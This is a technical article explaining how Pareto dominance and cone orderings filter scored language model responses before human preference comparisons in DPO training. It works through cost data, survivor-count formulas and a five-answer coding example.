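# Pareto and cone-based filtering of language model responses across several reward dimensions

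## Scoring responses on several dimensions before people compare them

Pareto filtering and cone-based filtering are methods for deciding which of a language model's answers are worth showing to a person. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it gives different answers when it receives the same prompt several times. Automated scorers rate each of these candidate responses on several reward dimensions, such as correctness, style and safety, and the filter discards any response that another one beats. Under Pareto filtering, a response beats another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Cone-based filtering discards more because it also uses the trade-offs that a particular person accepts, such as a small loss of style for a large gain in correctness. People then compare only the remaining responses, and their choices are used to train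 the model.

### How comparisons train a model

Developers train on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The older procedure, which gave that book its title, has three phases in the account of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. Next they sample two answers to each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

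$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance of being preferred. In the last phase, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty, scaled by a number β, for differing from the model it started from (the reference model).

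Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward function r, the model that best balances reward against the penalty takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. They then solve this for the reward. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so the shared term cancels. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this leaves the DPO loss:

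$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The ratio ρ(y) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response y, and the loss falls as the ratio for the chosen response grows relative to the ratio for the rejected one. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the loss is about 0.63. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

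The person provides only one bit of information per pair of responses. The loss does not record whether they chose the winner because it was correct or because it was easy to read.

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. In online DPO, the model generates responses, a person or another model labels a pair of them, and the model takes a training step before generating the next pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model both ways and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which another language model picks the better of two answers, with a correction for length. The model won 27.3% of its comparisons before training, 53.2% after offline training and 83.1% after online training. When the model used to generate responses was updated only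 every ten steps, the win rate was 81.6%. A reward model labelled all of these pairs, so fresh labels cost almost nothing. A developer who wants people to label the pairs has to go back to them each time the model generates new responses to compare.

### What a human comparison costs

Collecting more data from people is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, and puts a smaller contract at around 500,000 dollars. The early batches are used mostly for calibration, and data that a team cannot put directly into its training pipeline often becomes outdated.

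*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 1.30 dollars per human preference sample, against roughly one cent for a sample that language models generate and label on a helpfulness task and two cents on a summarisation task. The human figure is a rough one based on crowdworker costs that another group reported in 2022, and it covers only labour. Experts cost more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The study valued their time at 125 to 1,000 dollars an hour, depending on where they were recruited, so each comparison cost between 4 and 32 dollars and yielded one bit of information. Long answers take longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators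 needed about seven minutes to choose between two long responses to a deliberately hard query about a document. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that one response is rarely better in all respects. Their annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

On the helpfulness task, human data cost about 130 times as much as synthetic data. At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues trained on both kinds, the synthetic data did as well as the human data or better. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of three models; on summarisation it never did. The case for dropping people altogether is weaker because the synthetic curves flattened within a few hundred dollars while the human ones on helpfulness kept rising, and because a language model picked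 the winners. The experiments also measured general quality, whereas a developer who wants a model to follow the trade-offs of one user or profession needs to learn those trade-offs from somewhere. Filtering makes sense for that developer, who wants human judgement and would like to waste as little of it as possible.

### Three kinds of automated scorer

Programs are the simplest scorers. A unit test runs code on a known input and checks the output, and the share of tests passed gives a score from 0 to 1. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns a binary reward. Such a checker has to recognise 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Programs can also check explicit instructions, such as Lambert's example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Programs are of little use for judging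 clarity or tact. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write more generally in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences.

Trained reward models apply more widely. Liu and colleagues trained eight of them, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had curated together. A reward model of this kind returns one real number with no natural unit. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. A reward of 3.1 therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and a developer who wants scores between 0 and 1 has to choose a rescaling. One number also covers at most one dimension, so scoring style and safety separately requires a reward model for each, or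 one model with several outputs.

The third option is a language model acting as judge. It reads the prompt, the response and a rubric, which describes what each mark means, and returns a mark. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use Prometheus 2, an open model specialised in evaluating other models' output. It gives each response a whole number from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality, and they rescale the marks to run from 0 to 1. With only five possible marks per dimension, many ties are likely. A judge can also compare two responses directly. Banerjee and colleagues had one vote 32 times on each pair, shuffling the order of the two responses, and took the majority. This picks a winner but doesn't produce the score vector that the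 filter needs, which is the list of a response's automated scores, one for each dimension.

All three kinds of scorer make mistakes. They are cheap enough, though, to run on responses that no person will ever see.

One could instead ask people for the score vectors. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* both scored documents against a rubric and compared them. Scoring a document took a median of 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison, and was less informative. Yang and colleagues had generated the documents at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers' comparisons favoured the better document 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Length confounds this result. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with those documents being longer. Even so, the time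 saved is reason enough to leave the scoring to machines and ask people only to compare.

### Where the filter sits

Plain online DPO samples two responses and asks about them, whatever they are. A filter adds steps between the sampling and the question. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample several candidate responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Score each of them on every dimension.
3. Discard the responses that another candidate beats.
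4. Choose a pair from those that remain.
5. Ask a person which of the two is better.
6. Update the model on the answer, then start again with a new prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure, MPG-DPO, follows this outline with some changes. The model produces eight candidates. For the discarding step, a simple regression predicts all eight score vectors from scores collected in earlier rounds. Prometheus 2 scores only the two candidates shown to the person. The person's answer is used both to train the model through the DPO loss and to refine an estimate of which trade-offs this person accepts. In the experiments, a large language model, Kimi-K3, took the person's place, so the results are indirect evidence about saving human effort.

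Other methods also try to use comparisons well, but without score vectors. *ActiveDPO* (2025) picks as many response pairs as the annotation budget allows from a large stock, preferring those on which the language model's own implied rewards are most uncertain. Zhang and colleagues object that the model's uncertainty is the wrong one to use. Suppose a user's past choices show that they will give up some clarity for a big enough gain in accuracy. The model may be quite unsure about a new pair in which one response is less clear and offers far too small a gain in accuracy to make up for it. Asking the user about that pair wastes a comparison, because their past choices already show which response they would prefer.

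### Five answers to a coding question

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that looks up a customer by name in a database, and the model produces five candidate responses, A to E. The correctness score is the share of ten unit tests the code passes. A language model marks style out of ten, and the developer divides the mark by ten. A reward model scores safety, for example whether a malicious "name" could make the code delete the database, and the developer rescales that score to between 0 and 1.

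The obvious way to pick a winner is scalarisation, which turns each score vector into one number. This number is usually a weighted sum of the scores, where each weight reflects how much that dimension counts. The last three columns show the weighted sums for three weight vectors, listed in the order correctness, style, safety.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Safety | Weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
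|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.84** | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.79 | **0.77** | 0.76 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 | **0.82** |
| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Someone who needs working code tonight might weight correctness at 0.8, which selects A. A team that has to maintain the code for years could reasonably choose the middle weights, which select B. A teacher who wants a clean, safe illustration and does not mind repairing it might choose the weights in the last column, which select D.

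A and B have the same safety score. A scores 0.1 higher on correctness and 0.3 lower on style, so A wins exactly when correctness has more than three times the weight of style. Few people could say beforehand whether they would weight correctness twice or four times as much as style. Equal weights are not a neutral choice either, because they tie B and D and rank A below both. The effect of a weight also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the style judge's scores were half as far apart, that would have the same effect as halving the weight on style.

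There is also no reason to expect one set of weights to fit everyone. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 annotators chose between pairs of solutions to the same Python problem that differed in only one respect, such as how heavily the code was commented. Unit tests cannot determine which solution a user would prefer, and a developer who fixes the weights in advance makes that choice for every user.

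Some results in the table do not depend on the weights. C scores below B on all three dimensions, so it loses to B under any nonnegative weights that are not all zero. E matches A on correctness and scores lower on the other two dimensions, so it loses to A unless only correctness counts, in which case they tie.

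## Pareto dominance and how many responses it removes

Pareto dominance is the general rule behind the results for C and E in the coding example. It compares two score vectors one dimension at a time, so it needs no weights.

### Definitions

Suppose that response a has scores a₁ to a_d on d dimensions, that response b has scores b₁ to b_d, and that higher is better throughout. There are three versions of dominance, which differ only in how they treat equal scores:

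- a weakly dominates b if a_i ≥ b_i on every dimension. Two responses with identical scores weakly dominate each other.
- a Pareto-dominates b if a_i ≥ b_i on every dimension and a_i > b_i on at least one.
- a dominates b on all dimensions if a_i > b_i on every one.

Below, "dominates" without a qualifier means Pareto dominance. Papers use the word "strict" in different senses. Zhang and colleagues use it for a relation that requires a gain on only one dimension, whereas *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one that requires gains on all of them.

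Two responses are incomparable if neither dominates the other. Usually each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension, but two responses with identical scores are also incomparable. Incomparable responses need not be equally good. A passes nine of ten tests and D passes five, so somebody who needs working code tonight will greatly prefer A, but the two are incomparable because D scores higher on style and safety.

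The nondominated set contains every response that no other candidate dominates. If one response dominates a second and the second dominates a third, then the first also dominates the third. Dominance therefore can't form a cycle, so the set is never empty, and every discarded response is dominated by at least one response in the set.

### Finding the survivors

The simplest algorithm compares every pair of responses, one dimension at a time. If only one response is ever ahead, the algorithm discards the other. Once each has been ahead on some dimension, the pair is incomparable and the algorithm moves to the next pair. N candidates form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and each pair takes at most d comparisons of two numbers, where d is the number of dimensions. Eight candidates scored on five dimensions therefore need at most 140 comparisons, which take negligible computation compared with generating the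 responses. Faster methods exist for large collections, though they make no practical difference for a handful of candidates. With two dimensions, for example, one such method sorts the responses by first score, from highest to lowest, then goes down the list and keeps each response whose second score beats all those above it.

The five coding answers form ten pairs. B dominates C and A dominates E, but in the other eight pairs neither answer dominates the other. A passes two more tests than C but does not dominate it, because C has a better style score. Removing C and E leaves A, B and D, so there are three pairs left to ask about instead of ten.

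### Ties

A and E both pass nine of the ten tests, and whether the filter removes E depends entirely on how it treats this tie. A filter that required all-dimension dominance would keep E, leaving six pairs to ask about.

Suppose a judge gives whole-number marks from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the marks are independent and equally likely. Two responses then tie on at least one dimension 67% of the time. On any one dimension, a given response scores at least as high as the other with probability 0.6 and strictly higher with probability 0.4. One response therefore Pareto-dominates the other in 2 × (0.6⁵ − 0.2⁵) = 15.5% of pairs, where the factor of 2 counts both directions and 0.2⁵ is the probability that all five marks match. One response scores strictly higher on all five dimensions in only 2 × 0.4⁵ = 2.0% of pairs.

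Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in real training data. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another that rose with the length of its written reasoning, up to 512 words. The model gave four responses to each prompt. Among pairs containing at least one response with mixed results (above the group's average on one reward and below it on the other), they counted 6,374 in which one response was better on both rewards. Allowing a tie on one reward raised the number to 52,421. Of the added pairs, 29,229 tied on correctness and 16,818 on length. When they used the dominance relations as extra training data, the model reached 65.0% accuracy on a tool-use benchmark with ties allowed and 63.5% without them. The difference is nine questions out of 597, from one evaluation of each model, so it is weak evidence that the extra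 relations were useful.

A tie may also hide a difference. A judge that gives two answers 4 for clarity may be rounding 4.4 and 3.6. If each mark in the calculation above is a rounded version of a finer score, then in about 60% of the cases where one response dominates another on the marks, the dominated response is slightly better on some dimension where the marks tie. That advantage is less than one mark, and many people would not care about it. But a filter that allows ties removes more responses partly because it ignores these small differences. Treating a tie as equality is easier to defend when two programs pass all the same tests than when a judge has placed two answers in the same broad category.

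Zhang and colleagues allow ties in their definition of dominance, but their filter applies a stricter test. Their regression predicts fractional scores, so exact ties hardly ever occur, and the filter discards a response only if another is ahead by a clear margin under every rule it checks. With plain Pareto dominance, those rules are the five dimensions, so the filter requires all-dimension dominance. It would almost always keep a response like E, however many scores the regression learned from, because there is no margin on correctness to detect.

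Two responses with identical score vectors do not Pareto-dominate each other, so neither removes the other. A program that mistakenly discards every response that another weakly dominates will delete both, and could delete the whole pool. If both are kept, a person can still choose between them and the model can learn from the choice, but the choice doesn't show how that person trades one scored dimension against another.

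### Dominance and weighted sums

Emmerich and Deutz (2014), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, describe scalarisation as the classical way to handle several objectives, while more modern techniques often return a set of options. The two approaches agree about dominated responses. If a dominates b, the difference between their weighted sums is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,(a_i - b_i) \ge 0,$$

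because no weight and no difference is negative. The two sums are equal only if every dimension on which a is ahead has zero weight. A dominated response can therefore share first place but never win it alone.

For a single pair, the reverse is also true. If a's weighted sum is at least as high as b's under all nonnegative weights, then it is at least as high when all the weight is on any single dimension, such as correctness or style, so a weakly dominates b. Ararat and Tekin (2023) state this equivalence for two dimensions in *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback*.

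With three or more candidates, however, a response can survive the filter even if no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. Take three responses scored on correctness and clarity: X at (1, 0), Y at (0, 1) and Z at (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another. If correctness has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the sums are w for X, 1 − w for Y and 0.45 for Z. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so Z never has the highest sum. The filter still keeps Z because it compares one pair at a time, and neither X nor Y beats Z for all weights. In general, a response never has the highest sum if some weighted average of the other score vectors is higher on every dimension. Here the midpoint of X and Y is (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than Z on both. If Z scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would have the highest sum for some weights.

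Whether keeping Z is a mistake depends on how the person judges answers. Someone who judges an answer by its worst quality would choose Z over X, which is entirely correct but unreadable, and Y, which is very clear but wrong. No weighted sum can represent that preference. Pareto filtering keeps Z because it assumes only that a higher score never makes a response worse. A developer who is confident that users' preferences follow weighted sums could safely discard Z as well.

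### Rescaling a dimension

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each dimension. If one response has a higher safety score than another, it still does after the developer doubles all the safety scores, squares them (if they are nonnegative) or applies any other strictly increasing function. Fill and Sun (2024) point out in *On the probability of a Pareto record* that such changes don't affect the number of survivors. They also don't affect which responses survive.

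Rescaling a score can change which response a weighted sum ranks first. Under the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B beats A by 0.77 to 0.73. If the developer halves every style score and leaves the weights alone, A wins by 0.67 to 0.665. The Pareto filter keeps A, B and D in both cases. This is useful with reward models, whose outputs have no natural unit, because rescaling them cannot affect which responses the filter removes. Rounding the scores can still change the result by turning unequal scores into ties. Cone orderings lack this advantage because they depend on how much of one score a person would give up for another.

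### How many responses survive

Suppose N candidates have independent, continuous scores on d dimensions, so ties have probability zero. Pareto dominance depends only on how the candidates rank on each dimension, so the expected number of survivors can be calculated exactly, whatever the distribution of the scores.

Pick one response and k of its rivals. All k rivals dominate it if it has the lowest score of the k + 1 responses on every dimension. The chance of that is 1/(k+1) on one dimension and 1/(k+1)^d on all of them. The response survives if no rival dominates it. Adding up the chances that each single rival dominates it would count cases with two dominating rivals twice, so one has to subtract the chance for each pair, add back the chance for each group of three, and so on. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule, and it gives

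$$P(\text{survives}) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (-1)^k \binom{N-1}{k} \frac{1}{(k+1)^d}.$$

Multiplying by N gives the expected number of survivors. Since N times C(N−1, k) equals (k+1) times C(N, k+1), one factor of k+1 cancels. Counting from 1 instead of 0 then gives

$$E(N,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{N}{k} \frac{1}{k^{\,d-1}}.$$

With two candidates and two dimensions, an average of 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 responses remain, because half the time one response dominates the other.

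The result goes back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*, where "admissible" means nondominated. Bai, Devroye and Hwang (2005), in *Maxima in hypercubes*, credit them with the same quantity written as an integral:

$$E(N,d) = \frac{N}{(d-1)!}\int_0^1 (1-x)^{N-1}(-\log x)^{d-1}\,dx.$$

Here x is the probability that a randomly drawn response dominates a given response, and (1−x)^(N−1) is the probability that none of the other N−1 responses does. Expanding (1−x)^(N−1) and integrating each term recovers the sum.

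| Candidates | Survivors, 2 dimensions | Survivors, 3 dimensions | Survivors, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.88 | 3.67 |
| 8 | 2.72 | 4.46 | 6.74 |
| 16 | 3.38 | 6.51 | 11.91 |

With eight candidates, the filter removes about two thirds of the responses when there are two dimensions, but only about one sixth when there are five. One response dominates another only if it scores higher on every dimension, and each added dimension halves the chance of that. With five dimensions, one response dominates the other in only one pair in sixteen, and a developer would need about 70 candidates per prompt for the filter to remove half of them.

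These are averages, and the number of surviving responses varies considerably between prompts. For two dimensions and eight candidates, a formula from Bai, Chao and colleagues gives a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the mean of 2.72. The textbook approximation for large N, (ln N)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, is too inaccurate to use at this scale. For eight candidates and five dimensions it gives 0.78 survivors, although at least one response always survives.

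Zhang and colleagues used eight candidates and five dimensions. When they replaced their learned cone with plain Pareto dominance, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model won 59.2% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 59.0% after plain online DPO and 60.7% with the learned cone. These results are consistent with Pareto dominance removing few responses, but the replacement also changed how the procedure chose pairs, so the filter may not fully explain them.

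### Scores that move together or conflict

Real scores are rarely independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, a response that is ahead on one dimension is probably ahead on the others, so dominance is more common. Suppose five scores are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of 0.5. Each score then behaves like the sum of a part shared by all five and a part of its own, with equal variances. One response dominates another if its lead on the shared part exceeds its largest deficit on the separate parts. The shared lead and the five deficits behave like six independent draws from the same distribution, so the shared lead is the largest with probability one in six. Either response can dominate, so a third of all pairs show dominance, compared with a sixteenth when the scores are independent.

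Filtering removes fewer responses when dimensions conflict. Zhang and colleagues, for example, score both completeness and conciseness, and adding detail will often raise one and lower the other. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, studied points drawn evenly from a region where the scores are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, so a high score on one dimension leaves less room for the rest. With eight candidates and two dimensions, an average of 4.09 survive, compared with 2.72 when the dimensions are independent. With five dimensions, the average rises to 7.8.

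Fill and Sun show that, with two or more dimensions, dependence between the scores can move the expected number of survivors anywhere from 1 to N. If every dimension repeats the same score, only the top response survives. If each response's scores add up to the same total, every response survives, because a gain on one dimension always means a loss on another. Fill and Sun also prove that positive association, a common definition of positive dependence, cannot raise the expected number of survivors when there are two responses, but they were unable to prove this for larger pools.

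Xu and colleagues' training data show that practice can differ widely from the independent case. In their groups of four, another response dominated about 75% of the responses with mixed results (neither consistently above nor consistently below average) when there were two rewards, and about 71% when they added a third reward for correct formatting. The formula for independent, continuous scores gives 48% and 28%, but it covers all responses, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Ties probably explain much of the gap, since the length reward had a ceiling and the formatting reward was either 0 or 1. A developer can therefore best find out how many responses a Pareto filter would remove by running it on a sample of scored responses, which requires no human comparisons.

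When objectives conflict strongly, the filter may keep options that nobody wants. Ararat and Tekin give the example of four radiotherapy plans, scored on their effect on the tumour and on the damage they avoid in healthy tissue. All four are nondominated. One has no effect on the tumour, but the filter keeps it because it also does no damage. The filter also keeps any response that is the sole top scorer on one dimension, however badly it scores on the others. In the coding example, it would keep a refusal to write the function if the safety scorer gave the refusal 1.0, because none of the five answers scores above 0.9 on safety.

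## Cone orderings: stating which trade-offs count as improvements

B scores 0.3 higher than A on style and 0.1 lower on correctness. The two are incomparable under Pareto dominance because B fails one more test, although many users would gladly accept one more failed test for more readable code. A cone ordering lets a developer count such trade-offs as improvements, in addition to the pure gains that already count under Pareto dominance.

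### Why preferred directions form a cone

Suppose the user accepts losing 0.1 on correctness in return for 0.2 on style. With scores listed in the order correctness, style, safety, the change (−0.1, 0.2, 0) is a preferred direction. This preference alone ranks only pairs of responses that differ by exactly those amounts, and extending it to other pairs requires assumptions.

Emmerich and Deutz name two properties of cone orderings, translation invariance and multiplication invariance. Under translation invariance, a change that is an improvement from one starting point is an improvement from every other. Under multiplication invariance, an improvement is still an improvement when multiplied by any positive factor, so a user who would give up 0.05 on one reward to gain 0.1 on another would also give up 0.3 to gain 0.6. The factor must be positive because multiplying by −1 would reverse the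 change.

If preferences are also transitive, the sum of two preferred directions d and e is a preferred direction too. For any score vector y, y + d is better than y. Because e is an improvement from any starting point, y + d + e is better than y + d, and hence better than y. It follows that doubling a preferred change gives another preferred change, since doubling adds the change to itself. We have to assume separately that shrinking a preferred change does the same, because someone might accept a noticeable exchange and be indifferent to one a hundredth of the size.

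A convex cone is a set of directions that is closed under addition and under multiplication by nonnegative numbers. In two dimensions it is usually a wedge with its tip at zero. Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, note that cones can express any dominance relation compatible with addition and scaling. Pareto dominance is one of these, and its cone consists of all changes with no negative entry.

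### Generating directions and inequalities

One way to specify a preference cone is to list some directions and include every sum of nonnegative multiples of them. For the coding user, the list contains a gain on each dimension, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the accepted exchange, multiplied by ten to give (−1, 2, 0). The direction (0, 1, 0) is redundant because it is half the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 0).

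The other way is to give inequalities that a change x must satisfy, collected in a matrix W:

$$C = \{x : Wx \ge 0\}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row requires that style not fall, since the user has not agreed to any exchange that lowers it. The second requires twice the change in correctness plus the change in style to be at least zero, so each 0.1 lost on correctness needs a gain of at least 0.2 on style. The third requires that safety not fall.

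Both descriptions give the same cone. All four listed directions satisfy the inequalities, and so does anything they generate. In the other direction, any x that satisfies the inequalities can be split up as

$$x = \tfrac{x_2}{2}\,(-1,2,0) + \left(x_1 + \tfrac{x_2}{2}\right)(1,0,0) + x_3\,(0,0,1),$$

and the inequalities guarantee that none of the three coefficients is negative. Weuste and Stiglmayr cite the general result, the Weyl–Minkowski theorem. Any cone with a finite list of generating directions also has a finite list of inequalities, and the reverse holds as well.

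Moving from A to B changes the scores by (−0.1, 0.3, 0). Style rises by 0.3, twice the change in correctness plus the change in style is 0.1, and safety stays the same. The change is in the cone, so B beats A. If the user demanded 0.4 of style for every 0.1 of correctness, the second row would be (4, 1, 0), the sum would be −0.1, and A would survive.

Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, response a cone-dominates response b if a − b lies in the cone and W(a − b) is not zero. This means that no entry of W(a − b) is negative and at least one is positive.

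### Filtering the transformed scores

These are the conditions for Pareto dominance, applied to Wa and Wb instead of a and b. A developer can therefore multiply every score vector by W and run an ordinary Pareto filter on the results.

| Response | Style | 2 × correctness + style | Safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | B dominates it |
| B | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 | survives |
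| C | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | B dominates it |
| D | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | survives |
| E | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | A and B dominate it |

Only B and D remain, so the only question left is which of them the user prefers. The Pareto filter had reduced the possible questions from ten to three, and the additional trade-off reduced them to one.

*Advances in Cone-Based Preference Modeling for Decision Making with Multiple Criteria* (Wiecek, 2007) states the general theorem that the two filters keep the same responses if the cone is pointed. A cone is pointed if it never contains both a nonzero change and its opposite. A cone given by a matrix W is pointed exactly when different score vectors always have different transformed scores, or equivalently, when the rank of W equals the number of dimensions.

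Pointedness matters because Wiecek lets one response beat another whenever their difference is a nonzero vector in the cone. Suppose W has the single row (1, 1, 1), so that all three dimensions count equally. The scores of B and D each add up to 2.3, and those of every other response add up to less. The changes from B to D and from D to B are both in the cone, so B and D beat each other as well as the rest, and no response survives. A Pareto filter on the sums would keep both B and D. In general, every response that survives Wiecek's cone filter also survives the Pareto filter on transformed scores, but without pointedness a response can survive the Pareto filter and fail the cone filter. Zhang and colleagues' strictness condition removes this problem, because W(B − D) is zero and so neither response dominates the other.

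The theorem lets developers reuse existing software for Pareto filtering. Checking a pair of responses takes at most one comparison per row of W. W has three rows in the example, but for other cones it can have more rows than there are dimensions. However, Weuste and Stiglmayr point out that responses with similar original scores may lie further apart after the transformation, so a rule that picks a varied subset by distance may choose different responses depending on whether it uses the original or transformed scores.

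### Agreement among all admissible weights

A preference cone also determines which weight vectors are compatible with it. The dual cone contains every weight vector under which no preferred direction lowers the weighted sum:

$$C^* = \{w : w \cdot x \ge 0 \text{ for every } x \in C\}$$

In the example, the gains on single dimensions require all three weights to be nonnegative. The exchange (−1, 2, 0) adds the requirement −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0, so correctness can have at most twice the weight of style. A beats B only if correctness has more than three times the weight of style, which is why the filter removes A. Of the three weight vectors tried at the start, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which selected A, is no longer admissible. The other two, which selected B and D, remain admissible.

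For every cone of the form Wx ≥ 0, a dominates b, meaning that a − b lies in the cone, exactly when a's weighted sum is at least as high as b's under every weight vector in the dual cone.

For one half of the proof, if a − b is in C, then w · (a − b) ≥ 0 for every w in C*, by the definition of the dual cone. For the other half, suppose every w in C* gives a at least as high a sum as b. Each row of W is in C*, because every x in C satisfies Wx ≥ 0. So W(a − b) ≥ 0, which means a − b is in C. A program can therefore check the few rows of W instead of infinitely many weight vectors, because if every row gives a at least as high a sum as b, so does every other w in C*.

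*Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cones to choose among language models rather than responses, and lists two special cases. If W is the identity matrix, each row is a single dimension, every nonnegative weight vector is admissible, and cone dominance is Pareto dominance. If W has only one row, the cone is a half-space, the admissible weights are that row and its multiples, and the filter ranks responses by one weighted sum. Cones between these two cases represent partial knowledge of the weights.

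Ma and colleagues express the partial preference "favor sub-objective 1 over 2" as a row (1, −1, 0, …, 0) of W. Each row is an admissible weight vector, so this one gives the second dimension a negative weight. If correctness is first and style second, a response that improves only on style no longer beats the original. Someone who means that correctness counts at least as much as style should instead add (1, −1, 0) to the generating directions. The dual cone then requires w₁ ≥ w₂, and a gain on either dimension is still an improvement.

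Adding a preferred direction makes the preference cone larger and the dual cone smaller. To dominate another response, a response then has to score at least as well under fewer weight vectors, so the filter ranks more pairs and keeps fewer responses. The exception is cones that are not pointed, which treat some differences as neutral. For example, if only correctness counts, A and E tie, so the filter keeps E, which Pareto dominance removes.

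When there are many reward dimensions, accepting one more trade-off may settle few additional pairs of responses. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. With two dimensions, accepting (−1, 2) widens the cone from 90 to about 117 degrees, and the share of pairs in which one response dominates the other rises from 50% to 65%. Each further dimension with no accepted trade-off halves both shares, so with five dimensions the share rises only from 6.3% to 8.1%. A developer who scores five qualities therefore needs to know several of a user's trade-offs before the filter can settle many more pairs.

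### Getting the trade-offs from a person

Wiecek proposes asking people for allowable trade-offs. For each pair of dimensions i and j, the person states the largest loss on i they would accept for a one-unit gain on j. If every answer is zero, the result is Pareto dominance. The coding user would answer 0.5 for correctness against style and zero for the rest.

In one of Wiecek's two models, the person divides the dimensions into those that may get worse and a "relatively more important" group that may not. The matrix has ones on its diagonal and the allowable trade-offs elsewhere. If correctness is the only dimension that may get worse, its row is (1, 0.5, 0), which is half of (2, 1, 0), and the model reproduces the cone of the example. The group's name is misleading here. Style counts as "more important" only because the user has accepted no loss of it, and some admissible weights give correctness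 twice the weight of style.

Wiecek's other model allows a loss in either dimension in exchange for a gain in the other, and the trade-offs someone accepts can then contradict each other. Suppose someone would give up 0.5 units of correctness to gain one of style, and would also give up 3 units of style to gain one of correctness. Making the first trade three times changes correctness and style by (−1.5, 3), and making the second once changes them by (1, −3). The total is (−0.5, 0), so a pure loss of correctness would count as an improvement. Wiecek's theorem for this model rules out such cases by requiring the product of the two trade-offs to be at most 1, and here it is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

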